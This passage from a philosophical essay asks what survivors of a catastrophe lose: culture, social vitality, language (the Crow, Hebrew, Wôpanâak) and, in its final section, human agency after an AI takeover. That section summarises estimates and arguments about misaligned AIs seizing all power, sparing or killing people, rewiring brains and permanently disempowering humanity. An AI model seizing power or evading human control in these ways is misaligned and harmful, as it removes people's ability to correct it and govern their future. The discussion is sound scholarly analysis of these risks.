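- **Strict priority:** the outcome that preserves more inherited culture is always better.
- **Threshold:** culture decides as long as both groups have well-being of at least 60. Otherwise, well-being decides.
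- **Trade-off rate:** keeping the old culture is worth 20 points of well-being.
- **Tie-breaker:** culture matters only if well-being is exactly equal.

The table shows which outcome is better under each rule.

| Keepers' well-being | Strict priority | Threshold | Trade-off rate | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Keepers | Keepers | Keepers | Keepers |
| 95 | Keepers | Keepers | Keepers | Builders |
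| 70 | Keepers | Keepers | Builders | Builders |
| 50 | Keepers | Builders | Builders | Builders |

Someone who values progress instead can apply the same rules in favour of the builders by holding the keepers' well-being at 100 and lowering the builders'. Every rule gives the same answer when well-being is equal, so a person's reaction to the original case shows what they value but not how much they value it.

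Strict priority has the most serious drawbacks. It would favour the keepers even if their well-being were 1, or if their lives were so bad that they wished they had never been born. It also doesn't help someone who values both culture and progress, unless they accept that one always comes first.

A threshold rules out the worst of these sacrifices, but small changes in well-being near it have implausibly large effects. With a threshold of 60, keepers at 60 are better than builders at 100, but keepers at 59 are worse. The rule is easier to defend if the threshold marks something important, such as everyone having enough to eat. But hunger comes in degrees too, and it is hard to believe that culture could justify any loss of well-being above the threshold and none below it.

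If culture is a tie-breaker, nobody has to give up any well-being for its sake. But one extra pleasant afternoon among the builders would then outweigh every book the keepers had saved. Culture would almost never matter, because two real futures would never contain exactly the same amount of well-being.

A natural improvement is to rank two groups by culture when their well-being differs by little, say no more than 10 points, and by well-being otherwise. But this rule can produce a circular ranking. Suppose the keepers are at 91, the builders are at 109, and a third group, who remember half of the old culture, are at 100. The keepers rank above the third group because the difference is only 9 points and they have more culture. The third group ranks above the builders for the same reason. But the builders rank above the keepers because their well-being is 18 points higher.

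A trade-off rate avoids both the sudden jumps and the circle but, as Fanciullo points out, someone has to explain why culture is worth 20 points and not 15 or 40. They also have to say whether that value grows with the population. With ten times as many people in each group, the builders' total well-being would be 1,000, and a fixed 20 points for culture would hardly matter. If the value of culture grew with the population, the same books would be worth ten times as much because ten times as many people could read them, which makes their value look more like a benefit to the readers.

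Despite these problems, a rough trade-off rate seems better than the other rules. People often make such choices without an exact rate, as when parents decide whether to give up a family holiday for music lessons. Suppose the old culture is worth between 10 and 30 points. The keepers are then clearly better with well-being at 95 and clearly worse at 65, with no clear answer at 80. If the builders' progress is also worth between 10 and 30 points, neither outcome is clearly the greater success when well-being is equal, but a difference in well-being of more than 20 points would decide between them.

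## A people who survived the end of their way of life

The keepers and builders are invented, but many real peoples have had to go on living after most of what they valued became impossible. The philosopher Jonathan Lear wrote about one of them, the Crow of the northern Plains, in *Radical Hope* (2006). The Crow, who call themselves the Apsáalooke, are still a nation, with a government, a college and more than 14,000 enrolled members, most of whom live on a reservation in Montana.

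Until the 1880s the Crow lived mainly by hunting buffalo, and they fought their neighbours, especially the Sioux, over the land where the herds grazed. Both the hunting and the fighting ended within a few years. Commercial hunters had killed nearly all the buffalo on the northern Plains by about 1883, and the US government stopped war between tribes. According to the library catalogue Archives West, the Crow first agreed to farm in 1880, and the government moved their agency to its present site in 1884.

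The Crow had already lost most of their people. The Montana Office of Public Instruction's *Crow Reservation Timeline* (2017), which draws partly on tribal histories, gives a population of about 10,000 in 1830 and about 2,000 after the smallpox epidemics of the 1840s. Government agents counted 3,226 in 1885 and 2,202 in 1892, about half as many as in the imaginary valley. An 1851 treaty had recognised 38 million acres as Crow territory, but by 1904 the reservation had shrunk to 2.3 million acres, about 6% of that.

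Plenty Coups (1848–1932), the best-known Crow chief of this period, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman, and Museum of Dreams' *The Chickadee Dream* recounts that the resulting biography first came out in 1930. He would say little about the years after the buffalo went away. "The hearts of my people fell to the ground", he said, and "After this nothing happened." Yet he had led his people through those years, travelling to Washington in 1885 with their demands and again in 1900 to ask for fair payment for a railway across the reservation and for jobs for Crow men.

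### Acts that stopped making sense

Lear sets aside the obvious explanation, that Plenty Coups was depressed. In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, an interview about the book, Lear says he wanted to know what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was trying to say something true. He says he doesn't know what Plenty Coups really meant and wasn't trying to find out.

Lear begins with the acts of bravery that the Crow called counting coup. A warrior might plant a coup stick in the ground in front of the enemy to show that he would die before retreating past it. According to Charles Taylor's review in The New York Review of Books, Lear thinks this mattered so much because the Crow's boundaries moved as they followed the herds, and they needed a way to make rivals recognise where their territory was.

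Before the reservation, a Crow warrior who planted his stick in battle could succeed or fail at defending it. On the reservation he could do neither, because he could still push a stick into the ground, but there was no battle in which this would mean anything. Lear compares two reasons why someone might be unable to order a buffalo burger. The restaurant may have run out because the last buffalo is dead, or restaurants may no longer exist, so that nothing anyone says counts as ordering. He argues that counting coup had become impossible for the Crow in the second way.

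This affected far more than fighting. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century, found that families named girls as well as boys after a famous man's exploits, and that the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge. Taylor points out that a computer designer whose industry disappeared could still be a spouse or an active church member. But it was hard for a Crow man to see what being a father meant if he couldn't teach his sons to be warriors.

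On Lear's reading, the Crow lost the standards by which they judged achievement and failure. People still ate, married and went to Washington, but could no longer fit what they did into a story that made sense to them. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

The rest of Lear's argument is about how anyone can go on from there. People in this position can't aim at a good life, because they no longer know what one would be. Plenty Coups relied on a dream he had when he was young, in which a storm knocked down every tree except the one that belonged to the chickadee. In Crow tradition this small bird was a powerful sign of things to come, and it survived by listening and learning from others. The Crow took the dream to mean that their way of life would end but that they could survive if they listened and learned as the chickadee did, though the dream didn't show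 what their new life would be like.

Lear calls this attitude radical hope, a commitment to a future good that people cannot yet describe because they lack the concepts to do so. They can still plan carefully. Plenty Coups favoured fighting alongside the United States against rival tribes, and said the Crow chose this course because it was the only one that might save their country, not out of love for white people. He also urged young Crow to study what white people knew: "If we learn what he knows, he can never oppress us again."

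The Crow also needed a new kind of courage, since they could no longer show it by planting a stick and refusing to retreat. Lear borrows Aristotle's idea that courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and describes a more general kind, which is to face a situation clearly and act well without knowing how things will turn out. In 1921 Plenty Coups laid his coup stick at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. Lear thinks Plenty Coups was planting it, in a new sense, to protect Crow land.

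### Success by standards that do not exist yet

If Lear is right, the survivors of a catastrophe might be unable to say what it would mean to come through it well, but one of his own stories suggests that their descendants might be able to. Nina Sanders, the first Crow curator of an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago, spent a year arguing with the museum over how to present the exhibition, which was about her people. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear says that Plenty Coups could never have imagined this use of the words, but would have understood it if he had lived to see it.

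The leader's old words suited this particular success. A warrior counted coup to make an enemy recognise a Crow boundary, and Sanders had made a powerful institution recognise that the Crow should tell their own story. This suggests that we can test new standards by asking whether someone from the old culture, given enough time to learn about the new one, could see why its achievements were worth having.

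Without some test of this kind, success would be too easy to claim. Suppose a remnant's descendants live under a cruel king and come to think that obedience is the highest virtue. By their own standards they are doing very well, and they may be sincere. But radical hope is hope for something that really is good, and people can be wrong about whether they have found it. The descendants' approval is only evidence of success, and weak evidence if the king imprisons anyone who disagrees.

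The test would also be hard to apply to the builders, who have forgotten everything. Someone from before the catastrophe might learn to admire their physics and music, but the builders would not have developed either from anything that person knew. They could therefore be a success without fulfilling anyone's radical hope.

Judging the hope is also different from judging the result. If another epidemic had killed the remaining Crow in 1893, Plenty Coups would have been just as brave, but his people would not have survived. So a remnant's hope can be admirable right after a catastrophe, when it is far too early to call the remnant a success.

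### Objections to Lear

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accuses Lear of confusing two kinds of loss. In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (Dreyfus 2009), he compares them to two ways that love can end. Someone whose partner dies still understands why they loved that person. Someone who falls out of love may find it incomprehensible that they ever did. Dreyfus thinks a culture has completely collapsed only when its old way of life has become similarly incomprehensible. Both of Lear's restaurant cases are milder, because people could still miss what they had lost, buffalo burgers in one case and restaurants in the other.

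Lear answered in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that he was concerned with practical intelligibility, which people easily overlook when they think about such losses theoretically. An old warrior might be able to explain exactly what counting coup was but have no use for the idea when deciding what to do tomorrow. This seems a good answer to Dreyfus, but it also makes the loss less complete. Someone who can still explain the old standards can teach them to a grandchild, who may find a new use for them.

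There is also evidence that the Crow lost less than Lear's argument suggests. In a 2018 grant application, *Cultivating Ourselves*, the tribe's own Little Big Horn College reports that 60% of Crow adults speak the language, which is hard to reconcile with Taylor's statement that "their culture is gone". The application describes recordings of hand games, warrior society songs and the annual Crow Fair, which began in the early 1900s. Some Crow stories are still only for winter, so the college uses software that can make recordings available at the proper time of year. The historian Frederick Hoxie, in *Parading through History* (1995), also describes the Crow as actively building a nation during the early reservation years.

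Lear could reply that the hope achieved all this, which may be true of the college and the fair. But the Crow never stopped speaking their language, so they must have kept many ideas about family, generosity and good manners along with it. It seems more accurate to say that the standards for being a warrior collapsed, and that these had shaped much of the rest of Crow life.

Lear doesn't claim that his account is historically accurate. Tucker (2009), in a review of *Radical Hope*, wonders whether Lear could have asked more about actual Crow lives and still have written philosophy. She also thinks he gives religion too small a part, since he won't say whether the dream had a spiritual or a psychological source but relies mostly on the psychological explanation. Taylor also questions whether people can keep up this kind of hope without faith in something, such as God, history or human resilience.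 If Plenty Coups trusted the dream because he trusted whoever had sent it, survivors who don't share that faith may find his example hard to follow.

The most serious moral objection came from Plenty Coups's contemporary Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, who thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the US government, which had broken many of its promises. Lear respects both men and declines to choose between them. Taylor thinks the book shows that Plenty Coups had the better grasp of reality, since he led delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep a large territory. But survival alone can't settle the argument, because the Sioux also survived.

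### The harm of social death

A count of the dead leaves out what the surviving Crow lost. In *Genocide and Social Death* (Card 2003), the philosopher Claudia Card tries to explain this kind of harm. She argues that people get their identity, and much of the meaning of their lives, from relationships with the people around them and with earlier and later generations. She calls this social vitality and its loss social death, a term she takes from the sociologist Orlando Patterson's work on slavery.

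Card argues that social death distinguishes genocide from other mass murder, and that it can happen without any killing. Her examples include forcibly sterilising a group's members and taking their children to be raised in another culture. In 1883, officials threatened to withhold food rations from Crow parents who did not send their children to school, and the first three Crow children went to a boarding school in Pennsylvania, about 1,500 miles away.

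Card questions the assumption that social death must be less bad than physical death, though she doesn't claim that it is worse. Social death can also make dying worse by taking away the rituals and company that help people bear it.

The philosopher Laurence Thomas disagrees with her about the Holocaust. He argues that American slavery cut people off from their ancestors' traditions from birth, but that the Holocaust did not do this to Jews, because the central traditions of Judaism endured. By the same reasoning, someone might say that a remnant has escaped this harm if enough of its culture survives.

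Card replies that a tradition can survive even though many of its people lose their connection to it. If a woman has lost her family, village and synagogue, she doesn't regain them when Jews in New York keep the Sabbath. She may remember every custom, but she needs other people to practise them with. Card says people who can't take part in the social life they remember have "only the memory of it".

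This reply is convincing, but it implies that the harm is temporary. If social death happens to particular people, it ends when they die or form new ties that matter to them. Card accepts that someone who takes on another religion need not be socially dead. Children born to a remnant might grow up with plenty of social vitality, even if they knew none of the old songs.

Card's argument therefore matters most for the first survivors. If the four thousand people in the valley are all local farmers, they keep their neighbours, their language and their weddings. If they are strangers from fifty countries who happened to be in the same shelter, almost all of them have lost everyone who shared their way of life, even though the number of dead is the same. The second group might rebuild better if it had more doctors and engineers, but it would begin with much more of the harm that Card describes.

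Some evidence suggests that survivors see their losses this way. *Social death and the loss of a ‘world’* (2017) uses Card's idea to interpret long interviews with people from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains in Sudan. The interviewees were all living in the United States or Britain by then, so exile may have caused some of their losses.

A natural plague could leave people just as isolated. Card would not call it genocide, because she thinks an evil requires wrongdoing, but the survivors would suffer the same harm.

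### Two languages that people speak again

When Lear spoke at Little Big Horn College, the Crow elders wanted to know how the Jews had survived as a people. They weren't sure that the Crow would still be there in fifty years, and they wanted practical advice. The Jews survived partly because they kept using Hebrew long after they had stopped speaking it at home.

Hebrew died out as an everyday language around 200 CE, but Jews went on praying, studying and writing letters in it. By the middle of the nineteenth century they were also publishing novels and newspapers in Hebrew. When Eliezer Ben-Yehuda moved to Jerusalem in 1881, Jews from different countries were already using it there to talk to one another. He and his wife Deborah spoke only Hebrew to their son, born in 1882 and often called the first modern native speaker. Ben-Yehuda also invented words and compiled a large dictionary. But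 village schoolteachers probably did more to spread the language, because their pupils spoke it with one another and later with their own children. By the end of the First World War, about 40% of the Jews in Palestine used Hebrew as their main language. Around nine million people speak it today.

Modern Hebrew would sound odd to a speaker of biblical Hebrew. Most speakers today no longer pronounce several of the old consonants, and they use the verb forms differently. They also use some old words for modern things. The word for electricity, *hashmal*, comes from the Book of Ezekiel, where it describes something glowing in a vision. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that the language is a hybrid of Hebrew and Yiddish, the mother tongue of most of the people who revived it, and he prefers to call it Israeli. Many other linguists consider it a later form of Hebrew with a lot of outside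 influence.

The Wampanoag of southeastern New England had far less to work with. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *jessie "little doe" baird*, tens of thousands of people once spoke their language, Wôpanâak, but by the middle of the nineteenth century nobody did. Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Mashpee Wampanoag linguist, began a project to revive it in 1993. As The Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025) explains, she had no fluent speakers to interview, and nobody knew what the language had sounded like.

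She did have documents. In 1663 the missionary John Eliot published a Bible in Wôpanâak to help convert the Wampanoag to Christianity. Constantine (2026) points out in *Language Reclamation* that Eliot learned the language from Job Nesutan, a Wampanoag man who also helped with the translation, and that Native collaborators received little credit. The Wampanoag also used writing for their own purposes, and PRI (2016) lists letters, wills and deeds among the project's sources.

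Eliot's Bible was especially useful because it was a translation, so anyone with an English Bible can look up what each verse is supposed to mean. Related languages that people still speak gave further clues to the sounds and missing words. By 2016 the project had 15 adult speakers and about 75 children at various levels. By 2020 there were more than 100 speakers of varying fluency, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe reclaims its language*. Baird's daughter is the first native speaker in over a century.

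News stories often say that Baird has resurrected the language. An article on the website Revitalization objects that a language is alive only when a community speaks it, and that the work of reviving one never ends. Card similarly distinguishes knowing a tradition from being able to take part in it. A dictionary gives people knowledge of the language, but a child also needs people to speak it with.

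### The same culture or a descendant

Every language changes, even when it is passed down without a break. Few English speakers today can read Chaucer without help, but every generation of children since then has learned English from adults who could correct them. The first people to learn Wôpanâak from documents had nobody to correct them when they misunderstood an idiom. They also had to guess at, borrow or invent whatever nobody had written down, which probably included most of what people said when they teased a child or gossiped about a neighbour.

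So it seems best to call both revived languages descendants of the old ones. Hebrew went without everyday speakers for much longer, but the break in Wôpanâak was more complete, because some people could always read and write Hebrew. Whether a descendant is good enough depends on what someone hoped to keep. The revival of Wôpanâak lets a Wampanoag mother pray with her daughter in their ancestors' language, but it doesn't let a historian hear how Nesutan's family joked at supper.

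Records alone would not have been enough for either revival. If the builders dug up Eliot's Bible, they might learn to read it, but they would have no particular reason to speak the language to their babies. The Wampanoag had a reason because they considered the language their own. People who want what they value to last, as Scheffler thinks most of us do, should therefore hope that some survivors remember that they have lost something, even if they can't remember what it was like.

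The Crow are having a similar argument about who will count as Crow. To enrol, a person must have "one-quarter Crow Indian blood", a kind of rule that white settlers introduced. KTVH's *Tribe considering proposal to make all members 100% Crow blood quantum* reports that in one year more members died than joined, which tribal leaders said had never happened before. The tribal chairman's original bill would have counted every existing member as fully Crow, according to Mabie.

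In a family whose members always have children with outsiders, the bill would have let two more generations enrol. The child of someone who is exactly one-quarter Crow is one-eighth Crow and can't enrol. If the parent counted as fully Crow, the child would be one-half, the grandchild one-quarter, and the great-grandchild one-eighth. The tribe's legislature rejected the bill in October 2026. *Crow Legislature rejects bill to expand enrollment* (Mabie, 2026) reports that supporters thought the tribe's continued existence depended on it, while opponents worried about stretching federal funds. Under the present rule, the Crow could in principle run out of members while thousands of their descendants still lived in Montana and spoke the language.

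### What a remnant would not have

All these peoples lived among others who had knowledge or resources they could use. Baird studied linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Hebrew had readers on several continents. Plenty Coups told young Crow to learn what white people knew, but that advice works only if someone else has the knowledge. If four thousand people were the last on Earth, they would have nobody else to learn from, however carefully they listened. They would also risk losing skills, as some researchers think the Tasmanians did.

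Outsiders also did much of the damage. They took most of the Crow's land, and officials pressed parents to send their children away to school. A remnant of all humanity would have no stronger neighbour to do this, so it might keep its customs more easily than the Crow did. Its main dangers would be hunger, disease and conflict among the survivors.

Old records would be harder to keep and to use. Little Big Horn College has 2,878 audio and video recordings, many of them on tapes that are wearing out, and it asked the US government for $330,422 to help copy and translate them. Some are interviews with people who remembered life before the reservation, in an old form of Crow that most of the community can no longer follow. KTVQ's *Little Big Horn College faces most serious accreditation sanction* (November 2026) reported that problems with the college's finances and leadership had put its future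 in doubt. If it closed, another library could take the tapes. A remnant that inherited them would need electricity to play them and someone who still understood the old form of Crow.

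## An AI takeover that leaves some people alive

If artificial intelligence caused the catastrophe, the remaining humans would live alongside something more powerful than themselves. Suppose AI systems seize control of the world and most people survive. The survivors are healthy, keep their languages, libraries and universities, and go on having children. But the AIs decide what happens to the Earth and everything beyond it, and people can never change that. These survivors may have lost only their say over the future, whereas those in earlier cases had lost most of their population, their technology or their culture.

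### How many people might survive

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if a takeover happened, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction would be around 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

If a takeover doesn't cause extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of deaths is therefore

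0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

With eight billion people alive, 35% dead would leave 5.2 billion, roughly the world's population in 1990.

These numbers depend on some unusual definitions. Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. AIs are misaligned if they go badly against their developers' intentions and no other group of people controls them. He counts people as dead if the AIs turn them into extremely different people without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the AIs. People who choose to have their minds uploaded to computers don't count as dead. Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead in this sense within 300 years.

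Greenblatt's 25% is not quite the chance that the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. He would call humanity extinct if AIs rewired everyone, even with billions of human bodies still alive, but not if everyone chose to be uploaded and no bodies remained.

Greenblatt expects everyone to die if the AIs have no reason to keep people alive, probably because the AIs' industry would use up or ruin the Earth. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and make them give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very slight concern for humans might be enough for them to spare people.

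He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have some such motive. Their training might leave them with a little concern for people, or other civilisations might reward them for sparing humanity. The reward could come from aliens they meet later, or through acausal trade, in which parties who never meet each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. But he also thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, or competing too fiercely to risk one. They might also never get around to it, as people often fail to do small, easy things they would like to do.

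After some adjustments, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15%. The rest of his 25% estimate comes from conflict over power and from AIs that want to harm people. Slight concern for people would help much less in those cases, because the AIs would have a reason to kill.

### Caring a little

Whether an AI's slight concern for people would save anyone depends on the kind of concern. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that counts each human death as −1, a star that people can use as they like as +10, and a star it uses itself as +1,000. This AI would consider killing eight billion people as bad as losing eight million stars. It would spare them if doing so meant losing fewer stars than that, but it would never give them a star just to use as they like.

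Eight million stars is very few on this scale. Our galaxy alone has at least 100 billion, and a billionth of the reachable universe may include whole galaxies. The imagined AI might therefore let everyone die even if Greenblatt is right about the resources needed to keep people alive. People would be safer with an AI that set aside a fixed share of whatever it had, as someone might give away 1% of her income however rich she became. The reader thinks the chance that AIs would care even a little is at most 10–15%.

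Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI's other preferences would distort any preference for keeping people. Humans who want to conserve nature might still remove its most agonising parasites if they could. Likewise, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to alter them.

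Even an AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" could give them a future few would choose. It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might upload everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone, so that whoever first mastered the system could rule it until the stars died out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples rather than predictions, because they don't expect AIs to keep anyone alive.

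The examples show that people could survive a takeover and still have terrible lives, but they are weaker evidence of how likely this is. An AI that understood people well would know they'd object to most of these futures, and it could avoid those futures if it gave the objections some weight. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs are unlikely to care in the right way if developers rush to build them, while Greenblatt thinks enough concern to keep people alive could easily arise by default. Greenblatt's definition of death covers the worst kinds of editing, so he doesn't count people edited in those ways as survivors.

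MacAskill gives a more recent and slightly more hopeful estimate in a comment on Hutchinson's post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). The post asks why people who give great weight to the distant future now worry more about catastrophes that leave humanity alive. If AI disempowers humanity, MacAskill thinks the chance that the species lasts beyond 2100 is more than 50% and perhaps 80% or higher. He points out that present civilisation uses only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. Another commenter finds a death rate near 35% implausible, and thinks that either fewer than 5% or more than 95% of people would die.

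MacAskill's figure is close to the 75% chance of survival that Greenblatt's implies, but it covers a shorter period. A population that the AIs spared in 2100 might not last another two centuries.

### Counting lives and counting potential

If an AI takeover spared everyone on Earth, and they and their descendants lived well for a billion years, the outcome would be as good as peace, judged by the lives of people now alive. Each additional 1% of people spared is 80 million lives, as many as would survive a war that killed 99% of people, as in Parfit's thought experiment.

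The same outcome may be close to a total loss when judged by humanity's long-run potential. Bostrom estimated that biological humans spread across the reachable universe could have 10³⁴ years of life in total. A constant population of eight billion on Earth would have 8 × 10¹⁸ over a billion years. The table assumes that the population stays at the size the takeover leaves.

| Outcome | People now alive who survive | Share of the possible future that people keep |
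|---|---|---|
| People keep control and settle space | 8 billion | All of it |
| A takeover spares everyone on Earth | 8 billion | 1 in 1.25 × 10¹⁵ |
| A takeover spares half of them | 4 billion | 1 in 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| A takeover spares nobody | 0 | None |

Nothing is lost between the top two rows if we count present lives, and nearly everything is lost there if we count potential.

Writers who roughly agree about what would happen can therefore describe it in opposite ways. MacAskill says that the human species continues in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also describes human survival as likely, with a good quality of life but only a tiny share of the universe's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares say that confining humanity to a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

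These judgements are compatible. A mother whose children survived the takeover could be overwhelmingly relieved and still think humanity had lost most of what it might have become.

But the two scales can conflict when someone has to choose what to work on. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover, which would kill half of humanity. One project would reduce that chance to 19%, and another would ensure that a takeover killed nobody. The first would save 40 million lives in expectation and the second 800 million. But if people would otherwise settle space, the first project would also protect 1% of humanity's potential, while the second would protect less than a trillionth of 1%.

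How much potential humanity would lose depends on whether people would ever have left the Earth. If they would have stayed, as in Cremer and Kemp's sustainable billion years, humanity would lose no years of life to AIs that left the planet alone, though people would still lose control. Frick's view also makes the loss look much smaller, because eight billion flourishing people can keep humanity going without settling other galaxies.

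### Survival, capacity and agency

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this loss of control as separate from other losses. Sienicki and Sienicki judge an outcome by whether humans survive biologically, whether they keep enough civilisational capacity for a viable future, and whether they have meaningful agency. Agency here means people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, through suitable institutions. People can have it without supervising everything AI does.

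Applied to the cases so far, these distinctions give the following results:

| Case | Survival | Civilisational capacity | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four thousand people in a valley | Yes | Mostly lost, perhaps recoverable | Yes, within their means |
| Ten million permanent foragers | Yes | Lost | Yes, within their means |
| Everyone spared by an AI takeover | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extinction | No | No | No |

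Sienicki and Sienicki count the permanent loss of any one of these as an existential catastrophe if it destroys or drastically reduces humanity's potential. An existential catastrophe could therefore leave billions of people alive, healthy and prosperous.

A takeover, as Greenblatt defines it, gives AIs effectively all power. Only about a quarter of takeovers would cause extinction, but all of them would permanently disempower people if the AIs kept that power forever. The same forecast could therefore give an estimate of existential risk from takeovers that is four times as high as its estimate of extinction risk.

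It's uncertain whether a loss of agency would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the term only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining their influence, so a long period of dependence isn't enough. Hutchinson observes that dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and that advanced AI might prevent this by making rulers immortal. AIs that ruled by themselves wouldn't age either. But Hutchinson also has a strong intuition that most attempts to shape the distant future have effects that fade over time, and she isn't sure how much AI would change that.

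### Whether agency is something else to save

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three ways people could lose power. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation takes away their ability to build good lives, for example by depriving them of food, shelter or friendships. Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. People on a well-kept Earth could escape incapacitation and still be disenfranchised.

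Power over people doesn't always disempower them. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their benefit. AIs that had seized power wouldn't have that consent, even if they treated people just as well.

Agency is partly independent of the capacity for progress. People on a spared Earth might write novels, prove theorems and cure diseases for a billion years without influencing anything the AIs did elsewhere. The ten million foragers can run their own affairs even though they never build another engine. But some kinds of progress need agency. If the AIs imposed an unjust law, people might understand what was wrong with it and still be unable to change it.

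A comparison of two possible Earths can help show whether agency matters for its own sake. People live equally well on both and make the same discoveries, but only on the first could they vote the AIs out of power at any time, though they never want to. On the total view, these outcomes are equally good. Someone might still prefer the first because of an account of domination that Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On that account, being able to control people can be enough to dominate them, even if nobody uses that ability, as when a slave has a kind master.

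One difficulty with valuing humanity's agency in this way is that most individuals already have almost no influence over civilisation. If one human dictator ruled the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be shaping civilisation. Yet a farmer under that dictator would have no more say than a farmer ruled by AIs. The thing worth saving seems to be a system in which many people share control and can remove whoever governs badly. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence should be divided among people, but this may matter as much as whether the rulers are human.

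Agency is also valuable as insurance. People who could vote the AIs out would have a remedy if the AIs began to treat them worse. They could also act on a discovery that they had been wrong about what makes life good, which is the ability Bostrom wants to preserve.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without controlling AI systems directly. A patient, for example, doesn't guide the surgeon's hands but can refuse the operation. After a takeover, people would have no such right, and would keep what they cared about only as long as it suited the AIs.

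On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the AI company OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" if it meant losing human control of what comes next. They also warn that people may be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. Good treatment by AIs would therefore not satisfy them.

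If humanity could never reach technological maturity without superintelligence, Altman and Brockman's preference could lead to what Bostrom would classify as permanent stagnation, which is also an existential catastrophe. They would apparently rather accept that than lose control. But they do not rule out superintelligence, and they think the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

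*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might do better in every respect. Handing over decisions might even give people more effective control over their situation, so refusing could be a grave mistake. This is a good reason not to treat every transfer of power as a disaster, but it doesn't make a takeover by misaligned AIs any more attractive, because people haven't chosen it and the AIs don't share their aims.

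### If the AIs' own lives count

The table of lives and potential treats everything beyond the Earth as lost. In the earlier catastrophes, nobody else used what the survivors couldn't reach, but after an AI takeover the AIs would. MacAskill thinks AI would spread to the stars in essentially every scenario where it disempowers humanity. For him, AI safety is therefore about who should guide the long-term future, since there will be one whether or not AI takes over.

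On the total view, the AIs' well-being would count as much as anyone's. Let w be the value of their civilisation divided by the value of a future in which people keep control and settle space. Even if w were 1%, the AI civilisation would be worth about 12 trillion times as much as eight billion people living on Earth for a billion years, so whether the AIs spared humanity would make almost no difference to the total. If w were above 1, the takeover would be better than human control. If the AIs filled the universe with suffering minds, w would be negative, and an empty universe would be better than the takeover.

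There are some reasons to think w could be high. If consciousness arises in any sufficiently sophisticated mind, the AIs might enjoy achieving their goals, however odd those goals seem to us. AIs that learned from human writing might also share many human ideas about what is worth having. And the comparison is with what people would actually do with the universe, which might not be very good either, since few people aim to create as much happiness as possible.

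Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned this optimism in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He thinks people who would welcome any AI descendants are comparing them to children, when comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. A company that automated itself and spread through the galaxy in pursuit of profit might never create anything worth having.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI might act on something like curiosity without being conscious, and then its discoveries would add no value on the total view. They also imagine an AI that shares every human value except the desire for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. This second case is a weaker objection on the total view, because each repetition could be as happy as the last. It matters more to people who, like Parfit, care about creativity and achievement.

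Other theories give the AIs' lives less weight. Someone who is neutral about extra lives doesn't think a galaxy of happy AIs makes the outcome better, so for them the number of living people spared still matters a great deal. The loyalty to our own kind that Bernard Williams defends also gives people a reason to prefer a human future. Sienicki and Sienicki classify human extinction as existential on the assumption that it would end humanity's prospects. They accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification.

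Nobody yet knows whether such AIs would be conscious or have good lives. That uncertainty is a reason to keep control even on the total view, because a takeover would end people's chance to understand artificial minds better before deciding whether to create happy ones.
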